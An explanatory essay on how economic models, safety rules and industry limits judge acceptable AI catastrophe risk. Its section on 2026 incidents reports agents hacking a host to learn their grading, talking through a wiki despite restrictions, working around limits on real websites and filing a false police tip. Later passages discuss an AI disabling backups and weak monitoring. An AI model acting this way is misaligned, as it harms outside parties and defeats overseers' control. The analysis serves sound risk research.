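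Kapoor and Narayanan developed this argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). When computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, companies paid people to report flaws, improved their software and got better at installing fixes, and society did not restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan think restricting powerful AI would delay its spread by only a few months, and that a single discovery that made AI cheaper to train could defeat the policy. They admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended and that the transition will not be smooth by default.

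This history supports relying on resilience against harms that resemble computer worms. The worms were expensive, but their victims could still install a fix, so they are weak evidence about a failure that leaves nobody able to respond.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI does disastrous harm that nobody intended, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. But a speculative risk can still be worth acting on. If a project is equally likely to carry no risk of catastrophe or a 4 percent risk, the overall probability of catastrophe is 2 percent. As with the dam in the valley, it may be better to find out the true risk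 before taking a step that nobody can undo.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* similarly objects to giving speculative risks low priority. It also disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control AI without aligning it. Narayanan and Kapoor limit their own argument by excluding military AI, and they concede that a company powerful enough to control almost every consumer device could do catastrophic damage through one faulty system. Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that their framework holds unless there is a break with past progress, for example because AI begins to improve itself.

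### Which AI harms fit the economic models

The models of crime and security spending work best under five conditions:

1. The losses come from many separate events, so that they average out.
2. People discover a failure soon enough to change their precautions.
3. Someone can repair the harm or compensate the victims.
4. The party responsible still exists and can pay a penalty.
5. People know roughly how large the loss will be.

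The table applies these conditions to several AI harms. The entries are rough judgments, and a particular case may differ.

| Harm | Many separate events | Prompt discovery | Repairable harm | Someone left to penalize | Known size of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud that uses AI | Yes | Usually | Yes | Often | Yes |
| Faulty AI-written code in ordinary software | Yes | Often | Usually | Yes | Roughly |
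| Unintended actions by AI agents on websites | Yes | Not always | Usually | Yes | Roughly |
| Chatbots that worsen a user's delusions | Yes | Often slow | Not after a death | Yes | Disputed |
| AI-assisted attacks on hospitals or power grids | Not always | Usually | Partly | Sometimes | Poorly |
| A pandemic started with help from AI | No | Perhaps too late | Mostly not | Perhaps | No |
| Loss of control over an AI able to defeat humanity | No | Perhaps too late | No | No | No |

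Firms can treat the first two harms much as they already treat card fraud and software bugs, and accept some of each.

A death caused by a chatbot is different because nobody can reverse it. It is still not an unrecoverable failure in the full sense, since the company can change the chatbot and a court can make the company pay. Someone who shares Keating's view will deny that such deaths have an optimal number, but society can at least learn from them and prevent more.

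None of the conditions holds for loss of control, so a company's success in handling the harms at the top of the table is weak evidence that it could prevent a loss of control.

A harm can also move down the table as AI spreads. If a thousand firms all use the same AI instead of different programs, a single flaw can affect all of them on the same day rather than just one firm.

### Unintended actions in 2026

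Several incidents in 2026 tested these conditions. In the most prominent, hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) also describes agents that used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and others that attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious programs.

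Anthropic reported similar behavior in October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

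Fortune and The Business Times reported that month on one of these cases, in which the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable."

These failures were recoverable because they did limited harm and both companies survived to answer for them and change their practices. The Philadelphia case did not meet the condition of prompt discovery. A false tip does little more harm after two months than after one day, but the harm from other errors accumulates. An agent that does $1,000 of damage a day costs $1,000 if stopped after a day and about $60,000 if it runs for two months. If the daily damage doubled every week, it would be nearly 400 times as large by the end.

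The incidents also weaken one part of the case for gradual deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have to work reliably in low-stakes settings before people trust it in higher-stakes ones. Testing is a safe way to discover failures only if their effects can't spread beyond the test, but many of these incidents happened during testing because the tests were connected to the outside world.

However, the incidents drew a stronger response than earlier warnings, which Yudkowsky and Soares say people met with a "collective shrug." Kapoor and Narayanan write that the incidents intensified concern about AI safety, and that warnings of catastrophe increasingly reached the public along with calls to slow AI development. It is too early to know whether the lessons will carry over to more capable systems.

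### Why cyberattacks have killed few people

People have predicted digital catastrophes before. In the early 2010s, US defense secretary Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor." Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in the Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium* why no such attack has happened. The 2017 WannaCry and NotPetya attacks together did more than $10 billion of damage, yet official statistics in most developed countries attribute no deaths to cyberattacks.

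Martin's main explanation is that people have not handed human safety over entirely to computers. When Britain's air traffic control system failed by accident in August 2023, airlines canceled huge numbers of flights, but every plane already in the air landed safely using backup communications and manual flying. When railway signals fail, trains should stop. A hacker can therefore cause chaos in transport without causing mass deaths.

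Health care is the exception. Criminals often attack hospitals with ransomware, which locks up computers until the victim pays. A University of Minnesota study that Martin cites estimated that such attacks killed 42 to 67 American Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. Hospitals can't stop work until their computers recover, because their patients are already ill.

Martin gives two further reasons. First, only a few governments have been able to carry out the most destructive attacks, and they have had to consider how their enemies would respond. Second, defenders have been able to use the same tools as attackers. He thinks this balance can survive AI if defenders keep up. He is more worried that AI will make powerful attacks cheaper and easier, letting terrorist groups that don't fear retaliation carry them out.

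Whether AI removes the first protection depends on how people use it. Martin calls this a choice and is encouraged by the slow introduction of self-driving cars, which gave engineers time to develop a safety model the public could trust. But backups are rarely needed, so a firm may cut them to save money. People kept as backups can also lose their skills. A pilot who has not flown manually for years may be little help in an emergency.

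Backups work only if they don't fail along with the main system. Suppose an AI that controls air traffic has a 1 percent chance of a serious failure each year, and human controllers handle 99 percent of such failures. The chance of a disaster is then 1 in 10,000 a year. If an AI also runs the backup, and half of the main system's failures also disable the backup, the chance rises to about 1 in 200, even if the backup handles the remaining failures as well as people did.

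*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines seven conditions that could defeat several AI safety techniques at once, such as deception by the AI or developers' unwillingness to pay for safety. Adding another safeguard does little good if it fails under the same conditions as the others.

A deliberate attempt by an AI to take control would be a harder test of backups than any Martin describes. A sufficiently capable AI might disable the backups first, whereas a broken air traffic computer does not deliberately disable the pilot's radio. The long record of safe landings is good evidence that backups protect people from accidents, but much weaker evidence that they would work against an AI trying to defeat them.

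Even people who disagree about how dangerous AI will become support keeping this protection. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) with three forecasters who expect superintelligence to be possible within a decade. The essay treats alignment as unsolved and recommends against letting AI control critical systems autonomously.

### Safeguards that make failure worse

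Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that delaying an AI failure could be worse than doing nothing, contrary to what most arguments about AI safety assume. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher first, so refusing it would be kinder.

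Their argument about AI has four premises. A serious failure will happen at some point. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result. Safety measures allow AI to become more powerful before that failure. People should not do what they expect to make things worse. It follows that people should not provide the safety measures.

The argument does not apply to sterilizing surgical instruments or locking a front door, because these precautions don't make an eventual failure more dangerous. There is some evidence that AI safety measures can make failures more dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor write that alignment training, which has made language models less likely to produce harmful or biased text, was instrumental in getting them onto the market.

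The conclusion depends heavily on the first premise. Suppose a safeguard has a probability q of preventing failure altogether, and otherwise delays it until the harm is k times as great. The safeguard reduces the expected harm if

q > 1 − 1/k

If the delayed failure would be twice as bad, the safeguard has to prevent failure more than half the time to reduce expected harm. If it would be 100 times as bad, the safeguard has to prevent failure more than 99 percent of the time. When failure is certain, any delay that makes it worse is harmful.

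Cappelen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that safety can keep up with danger. Safeguards rely on fallible people to design and operate them. They also require precision, whereas a powerful system can do great damage almost at random. Even if AI helps improve safety as fast as it increases danger, safety will sometimes fall behind, and a lapse will do more harm the later it comes. These problems make a serious failure more likely, but none makes it certain.

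Another reply is that people could learn from the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the same reasoning applies to every later climb, so the climber should never get chalk. Their answer works if she has to start again from the ground each time. But AI developers would still have their computers, data and methods after a small failure, so they could soon build a system as powerful as the one that failed, and then a stronger one. An early failure makes the later one less likely only if people stop or learn something from it. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they would, and this doubt makes it harder to justify withholding safeguards in the hope of a small disaster.

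Delay has some value even if a disaster is coming whatever people do. Postponing it by ten years gives everyone ten more years of life and researchers ten more years to look for a way out. Cappelen and colleagues reply that by making AI seem safe, safeguards may attract more investment and bring the final disaster sooner.

A LessWrong reader objected that the climber example does not fit the central safety proposal, which is to pause or halt AI development. A pause is more like persuading the climber to come down than like giving her chalk. Cappelen and colleagues themselves mention a ban on certain kinds of AI research as one policy that might follow from their argument.

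They also accept that some safeguards make a fall both less likely and less harmful. Handles fixed to the cliff would probably let the climber get higher, but she could also grab them on the way down. Keeping an AI system away from bank accounts and power stations similarly limits the damage at whatever point it fails. But if developers take that as permission to build a much more powerful system, some or all of the benefit will be lost.

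## How much AI catastrophe risk economic models and safety rules accept

The climber was better off without chalk because she was certain to fall. If a fall had been only possible, she would have had to weigh its probability against what she would gain by going higher. Economists have tried to make the same comparison for advanced AI, which might end human life but might also make people much richer and healthier.

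They compare total expected welfare with and without the AI, and count extinction as the loss of all later welfare. Suppose future welfare is W₀ without the AI and W₁ if the AI goes well, and the chance of extinction is δ. Using the AI is worthwhile if (1 − δ)W₁ is greater than W₀, so the largest tolerable risk is

δ* = 1 − W₀/W₁

If success would make the future 25 percent better, for example, the tolerable risk is 20 percent.

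### How much better wealth makes life

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this reasoning to economic growth, asking when society should continue developing AI and when it should stop. The working-paper version (Jones, 2023) begins with an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent for each year of use, with a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. Jones calls these risk figures "completely made up."

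Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times a year's consumption. A 1 percent chance of losing that year is therefore as bad as losing 6 percent of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10 percent gain from using the AI, so people should use it. At a 2 percent risk, it would be as bad as losing 12 percent, and they should not use the AI at all.

As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. With a 1 percent risk, they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion.

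| Risk aversion | Value of an extra dollar after consumption doubles | Years of using the AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One-half | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | One-quarter | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | One-eighth | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

When risk aversion is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, so satisfaction can grow without limit. When it is 2, satisfaction in the model is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Satisfaction is 6 today and infinite wealth would raise it only to 7, so people should not risk much to become richer.

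### Longer lives

In a second model, Jones assumes that AI poses a one-time risk of extinction at the start, followed by faster growth if people survive. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live 100 years on average. The table shows the largest extinction risk worth taking.

| What the AI brings if it goes well | Risk aversion near 1 | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 |
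|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and lives twice as long | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

With risk aversion of 2, total discounted welfare is 325 without the AI, 342 with faster growth and 350 with infinite consumption. Faster growth and a doubled lifespan together raise it to 458, because extra years of life are worth nearly as much as the years people already have, while extra wealth soon adds little.

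Part of the gain from longer lives comes from having more people, because Jones keeps the birth rate constant and the population grows faster when fewer people die. He also counts a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse should accept less risk than the table shows. The model also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the AI safer.

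The acceptable risk can change completely depending on whether future people count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people who are already alive, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. For example, someone with 40 years left who would have 400 if superintelligence went well would break even at a 90 percent risk of immediate death. This calculation gives no weight to the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct.

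### A tolerable risk of 0.28 percent

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider several ways in which AI could cause extinction. They ask whether AI able to do all valuable work arrives, whether it takes over the main decisions from people, whether its goals are misaligned, and whether it would resist correction if people later found a mistake in those goals. If the four probabilities are p₁ to p₄, the chance of disaster is

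p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each probability is one-half, the result is about 19 percent. The second term covers AI that serves people well at first. For instance, it might slowly pollute the environment without anyone noticing in time, or stop working after people come to depend on it for survival.

In their main case, growth is 1.75 percent a year without an AI takeover and 30 percent after a successful one, the discount rate is 3 percent, and risk aversion is 1.5. A planner acting for humanity should then accept

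- a certain extinction, only if it comes at least 196 years after the takeover;
- a single risk of immediate extinction, only if it is below 0.28 percent;
- a 0.003 percent risk of immediate extinction and a further risk 50 years later, only if the later risk is below about 1.2 percent;
- a risk that keeps rising with consumption, never.

One passage of the paper gives the second figure as 0.0028 percent, but the table it describes lists a probability of 0.0028, or 0.28 percent.

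The result changes enormously with risk aversion.

| Risk aversion | Largest tolerable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

When risk aversion is 1 or less, satisfaction has no upper limit. With risk aversion of 0.7 and 30 percent growth, satisfaction grows faster than the discount rate shrinks it, so total welfare is infinite. Even a tiny chance of an infinite gain then outweighs everything people have now. Weitzman's theorem describes the reverse, in which a small chance of disaster produces an infinite expected loss. Growiec and Prettner prefer a value above 1, which fits most studies of individual behavior.

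The 0.28 percent also depends on how much the model values a year of life. Welfare in the model is zero at a minimum level of consumption, and setting today's consumption at about 47,000 times that minimum reproduces the figures in the paper's table. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, while Jones uses six years. With his value and everything else unchanged, the tolerable risk rises from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

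Growiec and Prettner list nine estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction. The AI researcher Yann LeCun put it at less than 0.01 percent, a group of expert forecasters gave 0.38 percent, and the other seven estimates range from about 10 percent to more than 95 percent. A limit of 0.28 percent would therefore forbid the technology on every estimate except LeCun's. With a limit of 16 percent, people would still argue about the probability, because the estimates fall on both sides of that limit.

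The model also assumes that very fast growth requires an AI takeover, because human decisions would slow it. If people could stay in charge and still get much of the growth, they would have less reason to accept any risk from a takeover.

### What reducing the risk is worth

If AI development will go ahead anyway, the remaining choice is how much to spend on making it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins with COVID-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of a year's GDP to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3 percent of the people it threatened. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of GDP per person.

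This is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk, but spending may remove only part of it. In Jones's main example, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone within about ten years, and safety work could remove at most half of that risk. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The optimal spending in his model is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

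Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs. It was zero in a third, usually because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. These figures exclude future generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the main result from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP.

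The numbers in this March 2025 draft seem too high for its own assumptions. Jones calculates that removing all the avoidable risk would be worth 60 percent of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years costs 158 percent of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. The model seems to measure spending in ten-year periods and the value of life in single years.

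In a simpler calculation, by contrast, the best amount to spend is zero. Under its assumptions, spending a year's GDP, or about $85,000 per person, reduces the risk by 0.25 percentage points. That reduction is worth about $25,000 per person at $10 million a life, and even the first dollar spent yields only about 40 cents of benefit.

The case for large spending is much stronger if the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. If the risk over the decade is 5 percent, optimal spending in the same model, with matching units, is about 8 percent of GDP a year. But the researchers were not estimating the risk for one decade, and nobody knows how much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk.

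Growiec and Prettner find that people would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, even with risk aversion of only 1. The calculation assumes an economy growing by 30 percent a year, so even after giving up that much, people would return to today's level of consumption in about seven years. The figure measures how much they value survival, and society today could not spend close to that share on safety research.

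Growiec and Prettner call current underinvestment in safety "colossal," and cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. Readers can agree that this was too little without accepting their percentages. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without giving great weight to distant generations, already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

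### A monthly limit on risk

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) discusses ways to slow the most advanced AI development. One is to cap the existential risk each leading company may create, for example at 1 percent a month, with outside assessors judging the risk.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan studies whether a government could promise both a cap like this and a limit on delay. The paper takes its main numbers from the AI Futures Project. In Gan's model, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost everything. The chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent. The government allows at most a year of delay because a foreign rival might catch up by then.

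Gan caps the hazard at about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, or 4.9 percent in total. Without safety research, the hazard from operating the final model alone would be about 57 times the cap, so research would have to halve it almost six times. This would take at least 17 of the 30 months available, even if a company used all its computing power for safety. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet the cap within 30 months.

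One workable policy is to spend the first year entirely on safety research and then follow the original development path. The company's computing power quadruples during that year, so the path then takes one-eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to more safety research. The company keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At 69 percent, the total risk falls to 8 percent, but customers get no service until development ends and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years.

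A monthly cap gives less protection than it may seem to. If the hazard stayed exactly at the cap for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent, about the same as at full speed. The chance is much lower under Gan's policy because the hazard stays far below the cap for most of the period. A limit on total risk over the whole period would avoid this problem.

A second paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), compares taking computing power for safety from customers with taking it from research on stronger models. Taking it from customers, mostly early on, would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent and reduce the services they receive during development by 11.5 percent. Taking it from research delays stronger models, which also hurts customers later, but they still lose less this way if research uses more than about 64 percent of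 computing power. According to one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers.

Both papers' results depend on how much protection a month of safety research provides. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured this and chose a value that fits the AI Futures Project's judgments.

### Limits for reactors and aircraft

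Other industries already operate under numerical limits on grave accidents. Under safety goals the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set in 1986, the risk of a reactor accident killing someone who lives near a nuclear plant should be no more than 0.1 percent of their risk of dying in other accidents. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the limit was about 5 in 10 million a year. The commission also uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

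Engineers estimate such small probabilities by combining larger ones. If a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, and its backup generators fail in 1 of every 500 such cases, it will lose all power about once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate the first two figures from equipment records. As with backups for air traffic control, the real risk is higher if one event can cause both failures. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power, and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the backup generators.

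The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged five cores. As a rough comparison, that is about one damaged core per 4,000 reactor-years, a higher rate than the American benchmark, though only one of the five reactors was in the United States.

For large passenger aircraft, American and European regulators require that any failure likely to destroy the plane have a probability of at most about one in a billion per flight hour. They based this limit on accident records. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that a plane might have 100 possible failures of this kind and divided the resulting rate of one per 10 million hours among them, which gives one in a billion for each. They also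 require that no single failure cause a catastrophe.

No manufacturer can test a plane for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. Engineers calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure from tests of components, and watch for problems as airlines fly millions of hours. But the calculation can rest on a bad assumption. Boeing classified a malfunction in the 737 MAX's flight controls as less than catastrophic because it expected pilots to respond quickly. The system relied on a single sensor at a time, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the planes until Boeing changed the system.

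| Limit | Event | Evidence behind the number |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion per flight hour | A failure that destroys an aircraft | Accident records and component tests |
| 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Damage to a reactor core | Equipment records and about 20,000 reactor-years |
| 0.28% once (Growiec and Prettner) | Human extinction | Assumed growth, risk aversion and value of life |
| 1% per company per month (AI Futures Project) | Existential catastrophe from AI | Outside assessors' judgment |

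A company that stayed at the last limit for a year would create an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. That is more than 1,000 times the yearly benchmark for core damage, and a catastrophe would do far more harm. A cap this high makes sense only to someone who believes the risk would be much higher without it and stopping is impossible.

### How AI companies decide that a risk is acceptable

AI rules mostly don't include numbers like these. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, companies that sign the safety chapter set their own criteria for acceptable risk. They must define levels of danger in advance, usually based on what a model can do. They must also explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable and leave a margin for error. If they judge the risk unacceptable, they must not go ahead with the model. The code covers loss of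 control, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it doesn't set a maximum probability for any of them.

Company frameworks are similar. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk but doesn't specify how small the risk must be. Anthropic has one threshold for models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons and a higher threshold for new ones. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November, it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden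 jump in ability in advance.

A risk threshold is a stated level of risk above which an activity must stop or become safer. It differs from a threshold for what a model can do. Suppose 20 people a year try to get a model's help with a biological weapon, safeguards fail to stop 1 percent of them, and 5 percent of those who get help succeed. The chance of an attack is then about 1 percent a year. If 200 people try, it is about 10 percent, even though the model and its test results are the same.

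For misalignment, companies also rely on a written argument that the risk is low. In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's Risk Report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

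METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, METR concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The conclusion that the risk is low therefore depends mostly on the limited capabilities of current models, and more capable models would need a new safety case.

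There isn't yet enough failure-free experience with AI to show that the risk is below the limits in the economic models. Being 95 percent confident that a risk is below 0.28 percent per attempt requires about 1,070 independent attempts without a failure. Airlines make that many flights in minutes, but people may get only one critical try with AI that is able to take over.

### Who takes the risk and who sets the limit

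People generally accept more risk when they choose it and benefit from it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive says workers should face at most a 1 in 1,000 risk of death per year, and members of the public at most 1 in 10,000 when the risk is imposed on them. Airline passengers choose to fly, but an AI catastrophe could kill people who never used AI and had no say in building it.

Those people would choose different limits. In Jones's first model, with risk aversion of 2 and a 2 percent yearly risk, someone with average American consumption should reject the AI, but someone who consumes less than 86 percent of that average should accept it, because growth is worth more to them. Most of the world's population consumes less than that. But the calculation assumes that everyone's consumption grows by 10 percent a year, and a poor person who bears the risk without sharing in the growth has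 no reason to accept the AI.

In practice, a few executives and political leaders may decide how much risk to accept. Growiec and Prettner suggest that these people may be unusually willing to accept existential risk, or may feel that competition forces them to. Companies can also change the limits they set for themselves. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, a decision that the Center for AI Safety criticized in November.

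OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that no one lab, company or special interest group should decide the pace of AI, and calls for democratic processes informed by institutions able to evaluate frontier AI. But voters and legislators can't enforce a limit on risk unless someone can estimate it credibly. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a leading developer's proposed framework and found that the plan to override state laws was much more detailed than the measurement methods, threshold definitions or institutions that would assess the models. Governments would have to develop most of the methods, definitions and institutions themselves.
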